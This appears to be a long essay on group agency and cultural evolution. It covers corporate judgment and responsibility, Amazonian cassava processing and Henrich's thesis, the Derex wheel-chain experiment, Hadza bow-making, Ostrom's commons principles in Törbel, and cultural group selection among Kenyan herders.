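We can take the employees' company, including its rules and records, as the system over a few years. To run the goal test, suppose the maker of the guard goes bankrupt. Even if some employees have left, the company can buy a different guard, redesign the machine or stop using it. It passes if it has a way of keeping its judgments consistent. If it put every question to a simple majority, it might declare the danger serious and then vote down every remedy.

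In the pay case, the company's recorded judgments and its rule correctly predict that it will buy the guard, while the employees' opinions about the pay rise predict the opposite. So the company passes the prediction test against that simple alternative. An observer who knew all the employees' opinions and their commitment to the rule could make the same prediction, but with more work. As far as Jørgensen and colleagues' evidence shows, nobody has yet applied their method to a real firm.

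Groups can also judge better than their members. Suppose that each of the three judges has an independent 80% chance of being right about each premise, and that the defendant really is liable. A single judge would accept both premises, and so reach the right verdict, 64% of the time. A majority vote on liability would be right 70% of the time, and majority votes on the premises would give the right verdict 80% of the time. If the defendant is not liable, both procedures still make fewer mistakes than a single judge, though voting on liability is then slightly more accurate. The group therefore modestly passes the whole-over-parts test, but its advantage disappears if the judges share the same biases.

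Results vary most on the own-standards test. The employees decided for themselves what would justify a sacrifice, and they can change their minds. A court applies legal doctrine that others mostly wrote. Ordinary corporations fall between the two, because directors choose the goals within limits set by shareholders and company law.

### Who answers for a company's decision?

Suppose three managers must decide whether to reopen a chemical plant. They will do so if the valves are sound, the alarms work and the staff are trained. Each manager doubts a different condition and would keep the plant shut, but each condition passes by two votes to one, so the company reopens the plant and it explodes. All three managers can truthfully say they thought it should have stayed closed.

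If the managers saw each other's answers, they are still to blame for not objecting. But if they sent in separate forms and a clerk combined them, perhaps none of them could have noticed the problem. The fault then lies mainly in the procedure, which the company can change. This is the best argument for holding a company responsible as well as its members, and it applies to disasters like the sinking of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. It doesn't excuse individuals who knew of a danger and kept quiet.

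Agency alone does not settle whether a company can deserve blame. Strudler (2023), in *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, argues that even if some groups are moral agents, corporations are not, and that the state should not prosecute corporations for crimes. *Do group agents have free will?* (2023) points out that people often assume responsibility requires free will, yet philosophers have rarely examined whether groups have it. Tallant and Pouryousefi, in *From Trust to Corporate Agency*, argue for corporate moral agency on the grounds that people seem to trust corporations and, on most theories, only moral agents can be trusted. This evidence is fairly weak, because people also say they trust a bridge or a brand of ladder.

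Legal liability can rest on a company's ability to respond to penalties, which is less contentious than blame. A company that can take in a complaint, compare it with its earlier judgments and change its procedures will respond to a fine or a court order. A legislature can have good reason to make such a company pay its victims and repair its rules, whether or not it deserves blame.

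## Cassava processing: a custom that works without being understood

The employees who voted for a guard against electrocution knew what it was for. People also follow customs whose benefits they can't explain, including some that protect them from serious harm. One well-known example is how Amazonian peoples prepare cassava, or manioc, a starchy root that contains cyanide. According to The Conversation's *Cassava*, people domesticated the plant about 10,000 years ago on the southern edge of the Amazon basin. It is now a staple throughout the tropics.

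Some varieties of cassava contain little cyanide and only need to be boiled. *Why “Bitter” Cassava?* (Wilson and Dufour, 2002) reports that the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon have access to such varieties but mainly grow the more toxic ones, known as bitter cassava. The toxin keeps insects and rodents away from the crop, but it also makes the Tukanoans' main food poisonous until someone has spent days processing it.

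### How the poison comes out

Cassava root cells keep a compound called linamarin apart from an enzyme that can break it down. Chewing or grating crushes the cells, so the two mix and release hydrogen cyanide, which evaporates or dissolves in water. Cyanide stops the body's cells from using oxygen. *Tropical Plantains, Tubers, and Roots*, a 2026 review, puts the lethal dose at 0.5 to 3.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and the cyanide in fresh bitter roots at 100 to 500 milligrams per kilogram. Even at 3.5 milligrams per kilogram, the lethal dose for a 60-kilogram adult is 210 milligrams, which 700 grams of a fairly typical bitter root could supply.

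The Amazonian process varies from place to place, but its main steps are these:

| Step | Effect on the cyanide |
|---|---|
| Peeling | Discards the most toxic part of the root |
| Grating on a board set with fish teeth or rough tin | Mixes the linamarin with the enzyme, so that gas starts to escape |
| Rinsing, and squeezing in a basket | Carries off dissolved toxin |
| Leaving the pulp to rest for a few days | Gives the enzyme and microbes time to break down much of what remains |
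| Baking or toasting | Drives off cyanide that is still loose in the pulp |

The anthropologist Darna Dufour and her colleagues measured the cyanide in Tukanoan cassava at successive stages of processing. Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, report that it fell at every stage until the amount left was negligible. Studies of cassava elsewhere give a rough idea of how much each step contributes. *Naturally Occurring Plant Food Toxicants and the Role of Food Processing Methods* reports that peeling removes up to half the toxin. That seems high, because at the concentrations it gives (650 parts per million in the peel and 310 in the pulp), the peel would have to make up a third of the root's weight to contain half the toxin. *Processing techniques to reduce toxicity and antinutrients of cassava* reports that soaking, fermenting and roasting together remove about 98%.

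The order of the steps matters. Boiling or baking whole pieces of fresh root usually leaves at least half the cyanide in place, according to *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides*, probably because heat disables the enzyme before it can reach the linamarin. A cook who reasoned that more cooking would make the root safe would therefore be wrong.

The last few per cent matter too. The international safety limit for cassava flour is 10 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram. If we ignore the weight a root loses as it dries, removing 90% of the cyanide from a root with 500 milligrams per kilogram leaves 50, five times the limit, while removing 98% leaves 10.

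### Why the harm is hard to notice

Badly prepared cassava tastes bitter and can make people violently ill within hours, so anyone can learn that the raw root is dangerous. But small amounts of cyanide cause harm over months or years. They worsen iodine deficiency, which causes goitre (a swelling of the neck), and can injure the nervous system.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made this case famous in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Suppose a Tukanoan woman stopped processing the cassava once the bitterness was gone. Her family would enjoy the food and feel well, and if somebody developed a swollen neck years later, nobody would have much reason to blame the bread. Her neighbours couldn't warn her from experience, because the full process works so well that they would rarely have seen anyone with cyanide poisoning.

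Such poisoning is almost unknown in Amazonia but has been a serious problem in Africa, where cassava arrived from Brazil in the sixteenth century without the full Amazonian process. African farmers developed their own methods, such as soaking the roots for several days, and these work well if people finish them. When people cut them short, there have been outbreaks of konzo, a sudden and permanent paralysis of the legs that mainly affects women and children.

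The physician Hans Rosling investigated an outbreak in Mozambique in 1981. The harvest had failed and the government was paying record prices for processed cassava, so poor farmers sold all of theirs, came home hungry and ate roots straight from the field. They had always known that cassava needed three days of processing, so hunger explains what they did better than ignorance does.

Cognitive impairment is a less visible harm and comes closer to what Henrich has in mind. *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* describes studies in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where otherwise healthy children in areas with konzo did worse on cognitive tests than children elsewhere. The damage may begin at about one year of age, when children move from breast milk to cassava porridge, but parents could not easily trace it to the porridge.

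The continents differ in more than how people process cassava. Konzo affects people who eat too much cyanide and too little protein, and the Tukanoans get protein from fish. Drought and poverty have also made African outbreaks worse. But the link between shortened processing and konzo shows that the skipped steps normally prevent the disease.

### Copying, loss and deliberate change

Henrich concludes that people often do better by copying a custom faithfully than by reasoning about each step. Nautilus' *The secret of our evolutionary success is faith* quotes his argument that natural selection has favoured individuals who often trust their cultural inheritance over their own intuitions and experience. This would explain how people preserve a good process. He attributes the origin of the process to cultural selection, in which some practices spread at the expense of others.

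One mechanism of cultural selection is copying the successful. Suppose that a share *p* of households complete the process and the rest take a shortcut. A proportion *a* of the careful households are healthy, compared with *b* of the others. Each learner looks at two households picked at random and copies the healthier one, or either if they look the same. The share in the next generation is then

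$$p' = p + p(1-p)(a-b)$$

If 95% of careful households are healthy and 90% of the others are, the share of careful households rises from 50% to 51.25% in one generation. Rising from 10% to 90% would take about 88 generations, or some 2,200 years. The better process still spreads, even though nobody could detect a difference of five percentage points by looking at two households.

People also copy the majority. If each learner watches three people and does what most of them do, a practice that 60% follow will reach 64.8% in the next generation and 71.6% in the one after, while one that 40% follow will fall to 35.2% in the next generation. Copying the majority can protect a good custom from careless shortcuts, but it would have hindered the spread of the full cassava process while it was rare.

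Finally, practices disappear when the people who follow them die out or their groups break up. In 1995, Joseph Soltis and colleagues estimated from the extinction rate of groups in New Guinea that a single beneficial trait would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. Cassava farmers have had several thousand years, so this process could have played a part, though no records show how much it contributed.

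None of these mechanisms requires anyone to intend an improvement. A cook who grates more finely because she wants less bitter bread, however, is changing the custom on purpose, which theorists call guided variation. The Price equation, used earlier for bees, can separate selective copying from guided variation, with differences in who gets copied in one term and changes made during learning in the other. Real customs usually involve both, since people may try something new for one reason and their neighbours may copy it for another.

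### Faster wheels, but no better understanding

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues tested whether a device could improve without its users understanding it better. They asked French university students to speed up a wheel that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, so there were 20,736 possible arrangements.

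The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and the position of its centre of mass. Placing the weights close to the axle lowers the moment of inertia, so the wheel spins up more easily. A centre of mass that is high and toward the front gives the wheel a better start. Moving weights outward to improve the start raises the inertia, so the fastest arrangement is a compromise between the two.

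The researchers arranged 70 students in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries and could see the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Pay depended partly on how well the next student did. Afterwards, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster, or whether they would tie.

| | First student in the chain | Fifth student |
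|---|---|---|
| Average speed on the last try (metres per hour) | 123.6 | 145.7 |
| Understanding (correct answers out of 10) | 4.60 | 4.47 |

The best possible speed was about 154, so the chains closed roughly 70% of the gap in four handovers. Understanding stayed at about one answer better than guessing.

In 14 further chains, students could also pass on a written theory of up to 340 characters. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Most of the theories were incomplete or irrelevant, and only 6 of the 56 inherited theories covered both principles. Students who inherited a theory about inertia understood inertia better but the centre of mass worse, and the reverse was true for those who inherited a theory about the centre of mass. The inherited theory had narrowed what they tried, so they saw less of the other principle's effects.

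This is good evidence that people can improve a device without fully understanding it, but weaker evidence that they do so by copying rather than reasoning. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Olivier Morin objects that the students did not tinker at random, since they avoided arrangements that made the wheel worse in every respect. The researchers agree that the students had useful intuitions, but one of them, Robert Boyd, still thinks the evidence on the whole favours accumulated culture over individual reasoning.

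The design has other limits. Every student was a newcomer with only five tries, so it isn't surprising that the fifth in a chain understood no more than the first. No one had 25 tries alone, so the experiment doesn't show that a chain beats a persistent individual. The students also saw an exact speed after every try, whereas a cook never sees a measurement of the cyanide left in her bread. The experiment therefore supports Henrich for tasks with visible results, but his argument about cassava depends on the results being hidden.

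Reasoning plays a larger part in tasks that people find easier to grasp. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* describes chains of people who made baskets to carry rice. Even those who had never made a basket could plan one that worked. The study attributes this ability to reasoning about causes.

### What Hadza bow-makers know

Students in a laboratory have little at stake and no tradition behind them, so experts are a useful comparison. The Hadza of northern Tanzania get most of their meat by hunting with bows they make themselves. Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes interviews with 64 skilled bow-makers, aged 15 to 77, from five camps. Jacob Harris and Brian Wood asked them, for example, whether a stronger draw, or a larger gap between the string and the inside of the bow, would make an arrow fly faster,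 slower or at the same speed. They compared the answers with engineering research.

The bow-makers understood only some of these trade-offs. Older men did no better than younger ones, and no group of experts stood out. Some features of the bows seemed to follow custom rather than any attempt to improve performance. The bow-makers may know more than their answers showed, since someone can feel that a bow is right without being able to predict the effect of changing one dimension. Still, the questions were about outcomes that hunters see every day. Harris concludes that complete understanding is unnecessary but that causal knowledge probably matters for certain parts of the technology, a more moderate position than either side began with.

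Understanding becomes more valuable when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues, against both Henrich and Derex, that somebody who knows why a technique works can adapt it when the old materials or circumstances are gone. For example, the chemist Howard Bradbury, who knew about the enzyme, devised a way to make badly processed flour safer through a few years of research rather than thousands of years of selection. Cooks wet the flour, spread it thinly and leave it for a few hours while the remaining linamarin breaks down and the gas escapes.

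### Do cooks copy blindly?

Mercier and Morin question whether the Tukanoans follow even the last steps on faith. The early, laborious steps are obviously useful because they remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness. Only the resting period has a health benefit that nobody could see. When Mercier and Morin asked Dufour about it, she replied that resting lets the pulp ferment, which gives the bread a sourdough taste and a better texture, and that people often remark on how well a woman makes her bread. Resting also takes hardly any effort, though it does take time.

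Cooks who wait because the bread tastes better aren't acting on blind faith. But Dufour describes this preference as strongly cultural, so people may like sour bread because they grew up with a custom of resting the pulp. Mercier and Morin suggest testing this by offering both kinds of bread to people from other cultures. Even if everybody preferred the sour kind, its taste would not explain why it is also safer. Fermentation happens to make the bread both tastier and safer, and selection may have helped make the taste popular.

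The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that faithful copying keeps most customs stable. In his view, people reconstruct what they learn, and their reconstructions tend to converge on certain forms, which he calls attractors. If someone tells *Little Red Riding Hood* without the happy ending, listeners are likely to put it back. *Cultural Attractors* (Claidière and Sperber, 2024) adds the case of dry stone walls. No two stones are alike, so a builder can't copy another's movements, but gravity and the shapes of the stones lead every builder to make similar walls. Likewise, a girl learning to make cassava bread can aim for a familiar taste and texture and adjust her work until she gets them.

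Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, trace much of this dispute to confusion over how far learning preserves a practice and how far it transforms it. Both can happen in the same custom, but they should affect mistakes differently. If attraction shapes the recipe, cooks who make different mistakes should drift back to the same version, whereas if the recipe persists mostly through copying, their pupils should inherit the mistakes. Taste could draw cooks back to the usual resting period, but nothing comparable would reverse a change that affects only the cyanide.

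In *Subjective selection, super-attractors, and the origins of the cultural manifold*, the anthropologist Manvir Singh (2025) argues that people keep practices that seem to serve their goals, whether or not the practices work. This accounts for both good spears, which people can see working, and rain magic, which only seems to work. It also explains why people have often been slow to take up handwashing or boiling water, whose benefits are real but delayed and irregular.

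The same reasoning is a problem for Henrich. If delayed benefits are usually too hard to notice to make people boil their water, they probably weren't enough to make people rest their cassava, and a noticeable reward such as taste is the likelier explanation. Researchers could test this with low-cyanide roots, which are safe with or without resting, by offering cooks a starter that produces the same sour taste in a few hours. Singh's theory predicts that cooks would adopt the starter, whereas if conformity sustains the custom, most would keep resting their cassava until their neighbours changed.

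The evidence so far is stronger for Henrich's claim that a custom can outperform its users' reasoning than for his account of why they follow it. Tukanoan cooks may have waited out of respect for tradition or because they liked sour bread, but in either case they did not know about linamarin.

### Information without an agent

The custom contains information that none of its followers had. A chemist who had never heard of linamarin could infer from the steps that the root holds something harmful, which grating releases and water carries away. But containing information doesn't make the custom an agent. A key contains information about the lock it fits but has no goals. An agent must also detect its situation and act on it, and no part of the custom responds to the level of cyanide in the bread.

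People can deliberate even when undirected selection has shaped their customs. A cook deciding whether to bake today or tomorrow can weigh the taste of the bread against her family's hunger. Her reasons are real and affect what she does, even though they leave out the fact that matters most for her children's health. She may also have a good reason to trust the custom as a whole, because the people who taught it to her ate this bread all their lives and stayed well. Her trust would then be based on evidence, and would become blind faith only if she kept to the custom after learning that people who followed it were falling ill.

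### The four tests

The system here is the Tukanoan way of processing cassava, together with everyone who teaches and learns it, over several centuries. This system fails the goal test, although the cooks themselves pass it. Small disturbances seem to leave the outcome intact. Fertilizer Daily's *Cassava root* (2024) mentions grating boards set with either fish teeth or rough tin, so cooks who lack one material can use the other. But a cook who does that is pursuing her own goal of making good bread. The largest disturbance was cassava's move to Africa. People there found other ways to make the root safe, but they still suffered from konzo whenever hunger or high prices cut the process short, and nothing in the custom itself corrected this.

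Saying that the culture wants to protect its members adds little on the prediction test. It suggests that people would adopt handwashing as readily as cassava processing, and they have not. We can better predict which practices last from what people can taste and what their neighbours do.

The custom does much better on the whole-over-parts test. It is hard to imagine one person discovering the whole sequence, especially the steps whose effect on health takes years to appear, but generations of cooks discovered it between them. The wheel experiment also suggests that the whole can do more than its parts, but can't confirm it because it didn't include a comparison with solitary learners.

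Natural selection has no standards, but a community that praises one woman's bread and criticises another's creates a standard by which versions of the custom succeed or fail. If the taste for sour bread comes from the custom, then the custom has helped create the standard that preserves it, which a thermostat cannot do. However, the standard concerns the taste of bread, and the people who hold it also enforce it. If they all switched to rice, the custom would end, and only they would lose anything.

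## Village commons: rules that people choose and selection keeps

Some long-lived practices began with people who met, argued and wrote down a rule, unlike the Tukanoan way of preparing cassava, which nobody planned as a whole. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected many examples in *Governing the Commons* (1990), from pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems that many people share. One is the village of Törbel, home to about 600 people high in the Swiss canton of Valais. The anthropologist Robert Netting had already studied the village in detail.

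### Cows and winter hay in Törbel

Sharing a pasture gives each household a reason to overuse it. Suppose ten households share a meadow, and one more cow would give its owner milk worth 100 francs but cost the village 150 francs in lost grass. The owner bears only a tenth of the loss and so gains 85 francs, while the village loses 50 overall. If all ten households add a cow, each loses 50 francs. The ecologist Garrett Hardin called this the tragedy of the commons in 1968, and argued that only government coercion or private ownership could prevent it.

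On 1 February 1483 the people of Törbel signed articles founding an association to regulate the summer pasture (the alp), the forests and the wasteland. Outsiders who bought land in the village gained no right to the commons, and the existing landholders kept the power to admit new members. By 1517 the village also had a rule that no citizen could send more cows to the alp than he could feed through the winter. Families grew their winter hay on private land, so the rule limited each herd by the owner's hay land, which he couldn't easily expand.

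A local official fined anyone who exceeded the limit and kept half of the money. To work out each family's share of the cheese, villagers had to count the cows as soon as the herd went up the mountain, so cheating was hard to hide. All citizens voted on the village statutes, and the cattle owners met every year to elect officials and discuss policy. The officials hired the herdsmen and organised the yearly work on roads and paths and the repairs after avalanches. Netting found the winter rule still in force more than 450 years later, and the land was still productive.

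The villagers also owned gardens, grainfields and most of their meadows privately, so they knew both systems well and still kept the alp in common. Their arrangements had problems. SES Library's *Felderin irrigation system* describes a watering timetable in Törbel so complicated that it led to unequal shares, arguments over the shadow markers and occasional theft. Farmers made it more flexible by trading water with each other and buying it from the Church.

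Törbel's records seem to be good evidence of deliberation, since they describe people making and enforcing rules. They aren't enough to judge how much the villagers' reasoning helped the commons last, because Ostrom chose cases that had endured while others had failed. If hundreds of villages had adopted rules for bad reasons, a few would probably have lasted by luck, and their records would also contain signatures and votes. We also need to know what lasting commons share and how they differ from those that failed.

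### Ostrom's principles and later tests

Ostrom compared Törbel with Japanese mountain villages and with irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. The Spanish rules include some that 84 irrigators approved at a monastery in Valencia in 1435. Specific rules differed greatly from place to place, but Ostrom identified eight broader "design principles":

1. It is clear who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
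2. The rules for using it suit local conditions and match the rules for contributing labour, materials or money.
3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Those who monitor the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness of the offence.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply nearby.
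7. Outside authorities don't challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. In larger systems, organisations at several levels share the work, with smaller ones inside larger ones.

Most of these describe how people make and enforce rules, with little about what the rules should be. If Ostrom is right, the main thing lasting commons share is their members' ability to deliberate and act on what they decide.

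Fines in the lasting commons were usually much smaller than the gain from cheating, so fear of punishment cannot explain why most people obeyed. The political scientist Margaret Levi argued that people are willing to pay taxes if they believe others are paying too, and Ostrom applies the same explanation to the commons. Monitoring helps assure people that others are complying. Penalties can also take account of people's reasons for breaking a rule. In the Japanese village of Hirano, a patrolman once found thirty people, some of them heads of leading households, cutting poles in a closed forest. They needed the poles for their vegetables and thought the headman had set the opening date too late. The village only required them to make a donation to the school as a fine.

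Ostrom presented the principles as speculative and did not claim they were necessary for success. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 later studies and coded 77 cases. For each principle, at least twice as many cases supported it as opposed it. A case counted as support if the principle was present and the commons succeeded, or if it was absent and the commons failed. Most of the criticism came from theoretical papers rather than field studies.

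Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of these cases with a stricter definition of success, which required avoiding both serious conflict and damage to the resource. They split three of the principles in two, making eleven. Successful commons had an average of 8.7 principles and unsuccessful ones 4.3. Single principles explained little, but certain combinations were associated with success. Only 27 of the 69 cases had complete information, and it is unclear what caused what. Good monitoring may protect a forest, but people may also be more willing to monitor a forest that is still worth protecting.

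Experiments can settle the direction of causation. EGAP's *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts* summarises trials in six countries, in which community monitoring significantly reduced the use of shared resources and made users more satisfied with them. A larger package of reforms did less well in northern Namibia. *Community-based rangeland management in Namibia improves resource governance* (Coppock, Crowley and colleagues, 2022) evaluated a four-year programme that helped herders form committees, plan their grazing and combine their herds. The researchers randomly assigned 19 areas to the programme and 19 to a control group.

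At the end of the programme, 22% of herders in the control areas planned their grazing with others, and the share was 28 percentage points higher in the programme areas. Much of the improvement in cooperation was still there two years later. But the pasture did not recover, and by several measures it was in worse condition than in the control areas. Cattle were no more productive and households no better off. Herders in the programme areas were more likely to report uninvited herds on their land. Coppock and colleagues suspect that the new water points and the grass that participants had saved for the dry season attracted outsiders.

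This result supports Ostrom's first principle, because herders who could not exclude others had little to gain from restraint. It also shows that the survival of a village's rules depends partly on other groups, since people can deliberate well and still fail if their neighbours take advantage of what they decide.

### How fast selection among groups can work

In cultural group selection, practices spread because the groups that have them last longer, grow faster or attract more imitators. Richerson et al. (2003) apply the term "group selection" to heritable variation between entities at any level above the individual. The simplest form is extinction, in which some groups break up and others take over their land. A group can go extinct even if many of its members survive and join neighbouring groups.

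The earlier estimate for cassava, that a beneficial trait would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way, came from Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's study of New Guinea, where warfare was intense. Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle* reports that one anthropologist estimated that 35% of Mae Enga men died of war-related causes, and that Soltis and colleagues calculated that 18% of Mae Enga clans went extinct in each 25-year generation.

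Even at that rate, a trait spreads slowly. Suppose that clans with a useful rule never go extinct, that 18% of the others do in each generation, and that surviving clans fill the empty land in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of clans with the rule to clans without it then grows by a factor of 1/0.82, or 1.22, per generation. For the rule to spread from 10% of clans to 90%, that ratio must rise 81-fold, which takes about 22 generations, or 550 years. If the rule only halves the risk of extinction, it takes about 1,050 years. The villagers of Törbel signed their articles and had the winter rule within 34 years, so extinction could have done little to spread the rule in that time.

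Imitation can spread a rule much faster, because it doesn't require neighbouring groups to die out. Suppose that every five years, each village without the rule looks at one other village at random and, if that village has the rule, adopts it half the time. The rule then spreads from 10% of villages to 90% in about 45 years. Migration can also help if people move to prosperous groups and adopt their customs, because those groups then grow without becoming more like the places the migrants left.

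Both processes depend on differences between groups lasting long enough to matter. In the cooperation example used earlier for bees, cooperators always did worse than others in their group. An enforced rule changes this. In a village that fines people for extra cows, someone who ignores the limit may do worse than someone who respects it, while in a village with no limit, a lone household that keeps fewer cows just loses milk. Each village therefore tends to keep the rule it has, and selection can act on the differences between villages.

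### Herders in northern Kenya

In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) looked for traces of this process among the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, who herd livestock in the same dry region, compete for pasture and water, and raid each other's cattle. If competition between culturally different groups has shaped their norms, people should be most willing to help those who are culturally similar to them, even strangers.

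The researchers asked 759 people from nine clans whether they agreed with 49 statements about how people should behave. They measured cultural difference by a quantity called $F_{ST}$, the share of all the variation in beliefs that lies between groups. For a single belief and two groups of equal size, it is

$$F_{ST} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(p_1-\bar p)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_2-\bar p)^2}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

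where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of each group that hold the belief and $\bar p$ is the share overall. This is the same quantity as *r* in the earlier example of two groups with 80% and 20% cooperators, where it was 0.36. If the shares are equal, it is 0. Averaged over the 49 statements, the values ranged from 0.087 to 0.215 between the four peoples, but were no higher than 0.058 between clans or territorial sections of the same people. Genetic differences between neighbouring peoples are usually far smaller.

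Participants also judged 16 short stories in which somebody could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing a well or stealing livestock. The stranger belonged to the same clan, another clan or another ethnic group. Participants approved of cooperation less often when the cultural difference between their group and the stranger's was greater. In the statistical model, raising $F_{ST}$ from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the probability of approval, while geographic distance had no significant effect.

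The pattern fits the theory, but the test is weaker than it looks. Distance and cultural difference had a correlation of 0.93, so their effects are hard to separate. Handley and Mathew reply that differences in raiding norms, which were less closely tied to distance, best predicted cooperation. However, everyone who judged a story about a stranger from an unnamed other people was assigned the same $F_{ST}$ value, an average over all six pairs of peoples. The study therefore mostly compares a person's own people with outsiders in general, and can't show that people favour culturally closer outsiders over more distant ones.

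In some of the stories, the researchers named a specific people, the Samburu, and the result went against the prediction. Rendille participants more often approved of cooperating with the Samburu than with another Rendille clan, although they were culturally closer to that clan. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and they depend on Samburu friendship. Handley and Mathew suggest that deliberation among elders may have shaped this norm.

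### Objections to cultural group selection

Some critics think that kindness to strangers is a by-product of minds that evolved in small communities, where a stranger might well turn up again. Handley and Mathew answer that people would then be kinder to those who live nearby, but distance had no clear effect. This answer is not very strong, because distance and culture are highly correlated. Others suggest that people prefer those who follow the same rules because they are easier to coordinate with. Handley and Mathew reply that sharing a well or leaving a stranger's cattle alone requires sacrifice, while coordination does not.

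A third group of critics explains norms by the interests of the people who make them. This account works well for Törbel, where the landholders who signed the articles of 1483 protected their own access to the alp, and their descendants had the same reason to keep the rules. Those interests explain their votes without competition between villages, though competition may help explain why other villages had similar rules.

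The psychologist Steven Pinker has objected to the word "selection". In natural selection, random mutations arise and some are copied more than others. Cultural groups don't reproduce like organisms, and people often think up new practices to solve a problem. Pinker concludes that talk of group selection adds little to ordinary history.

In a later survey of five kinds of evidence, Richerson et al. ask whether cultural transmission can support Darwinian evolution and how well rival theories explain human cooperation. Selection in the broad sense used here requires only that some variants last longer or are copied more than others, so the variation need not be random. Pinker's objection still affects how much selection can explain, because it has less left to explain if people design good rules from the start.

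### Why a rule exists and why it is common

The philosopher Elliott Sober gives an example of a school that admits children to a room only if they can read at a certain level. The test explains why everybody in the room can read, but to explain why Sam, one of the children, can read, we have to look at how Sam learned. The two explanations don't compete, because one is about the make-up of a group and the other is about an individual.

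Deliberation likewise explains why somebody proposed a village rule and the assembly accepted it, while selection explains why the rule is common. Törbel may have adopted the winter rule because its citizens feared overgrazing and thought the rule was fair. Many other Swiss villages may have a rule like it because villages without one ruined their pastures or copied more prosperous neighbours. Selection doesn't make the citizens' reasons any less real, and those reasons could explain Törbel's choice even if most proposals made for good reasons later failed.

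Boehm (1996), in *Emergency Decisions, Cultural-Selection Mechanics, and Group Selection*, made a related case for including decisions in theories of cultural selection. Drawing on three detailed accounts of tribal societies, Boehm argued that anthropologists can directly study how groups debate their options in an emergency. These debates produce some of the variety on which selection acts.

A worked example shows how both processes can contribute to the same change. Suppose that 40 of 100 villages have the winter rule. Over the next generation, the following happens:

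| Event | Change | Villages with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 40 |
| Three villages without the rule ruin their pastures, and families from villages with it resettle them | +3 | 43 |
| Nine villages copy the rule from a prosperous neighbour | +9 | 52 |
| Two villages drop it to copy a neighbour without it | −2 | 50 |
| Nine assemblies work out the rule for themselves | +9 | 59 |
| Three assemblies repeal it after discussion | −3 | 56 |

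The Price equation separates the first three events from the last two:

$$\Delta p = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z) + \operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

Here *p* is the share of villages with the rule, and *z* is 1 for a village with the rule and 0 for one without. For each village, *w* is the number of villages, including itself, that take their rules from it. After the copying and resettlement, 50 villages take their rules from the original 40 that had the rule, so *w* averages 50/40, or 1.25, for those 40. For the other 60 it averages 50/60, or 0.83. The covariance of *w* and *z* is 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10. Deliberate revision adds a net 6 villages out of 100, so the second term is 0.06. The share rises by 16 percentage points, 10 from selection and 6 from revision.

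This split doesn't fully separate blind processes from thoughtful ones. The nine villages that copied a neighbour may have debated for weeks first, yet their copying counts as selection. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) combines the Price equation with Ostrom's principles in a theory of firms, and points out that the equation consists of covariances and involves no assumptions about causes. To find out how much deliberation contributed, we would have to look at what each village copied and what it changed. A village that copied everything its neighbour did, including its saints' days, was probably imitating success. One that copied only the grazing limit, and adjusted it to its own supply of hay, had probably worked out what the limit was for.

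Selection can also favour deliberation itself. If villages that monitor their pastures and revise their rules tend to last, after some centuries most surviving villages will have assemblies that do both. The evidence for Ostrom's third principle is consistent with this, though nobody has traced the process in a large set of villages over time.

### When selection and deliberation conflict

Competition can remove a rule that everybody would choose on reflection. Suppose that two herding peoples can each keep the peace or raid, and that the table gives the number of cattle the average household in the first people gains in a year:

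| | The other people keeps the peace | The other people raids |
|---|---|---|
| First people keeps the peace | 3 | 0 |
| First people raids | 4 | 1 |

Both peoples do better if neither raids, with a payoff of 3 each instead of 1. But if only one gives up raiding, its payoff falls from 1 to 0 while its neighbour's rises to 4. If more cattle can support larger families and more warriors, the peaceful people will shrink or lose its land, and its rule against raiding will disappear with it.

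Something like this may be happening in northern Kenya. Handley and Mathew report that raiding causes half of all deaths among adult men in one Turkana area. Herders know the harm raiding does, and elders periodically try to negotiate peace, but the prevailing norms still encourage raids on other peoples, while they forbid raids on nearly a million fellow Turkana. Handley and Mathew take this as evidence that selection among groups has overridden individual preferences.

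Careful deliberation within each people could also produce the same norm without any selection, because elders who expected their neighbours to keep raiding would have a good reason not to disarm first. In either case, the difficulty is that no assembly includes both sides. The peaceful relations between the Rendille and the Samburu show that groups can sometimes overcome this. Ostrom's eighth principle suggests a more general remedy, an organisation above the two groups that gives both a voice and can penalise whichever breaks the agreement.

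The other conflict is harder to detect because it occurs in the preferences that people bring to the discussion. Among the Turkana, a warrior's age mates beat him and fine him for cowardice. A young man who grows up with this may sincerely admire courage and argue for the next raid. If such admiration is common because peoples that lacked it lost their cattle, selection has influenced the debate before anybody speaks. Handley and Mathew accept that competition between groups may have shaped human psychology in this way over a long period, and that their data can't distinguish this from direct selection on norms.

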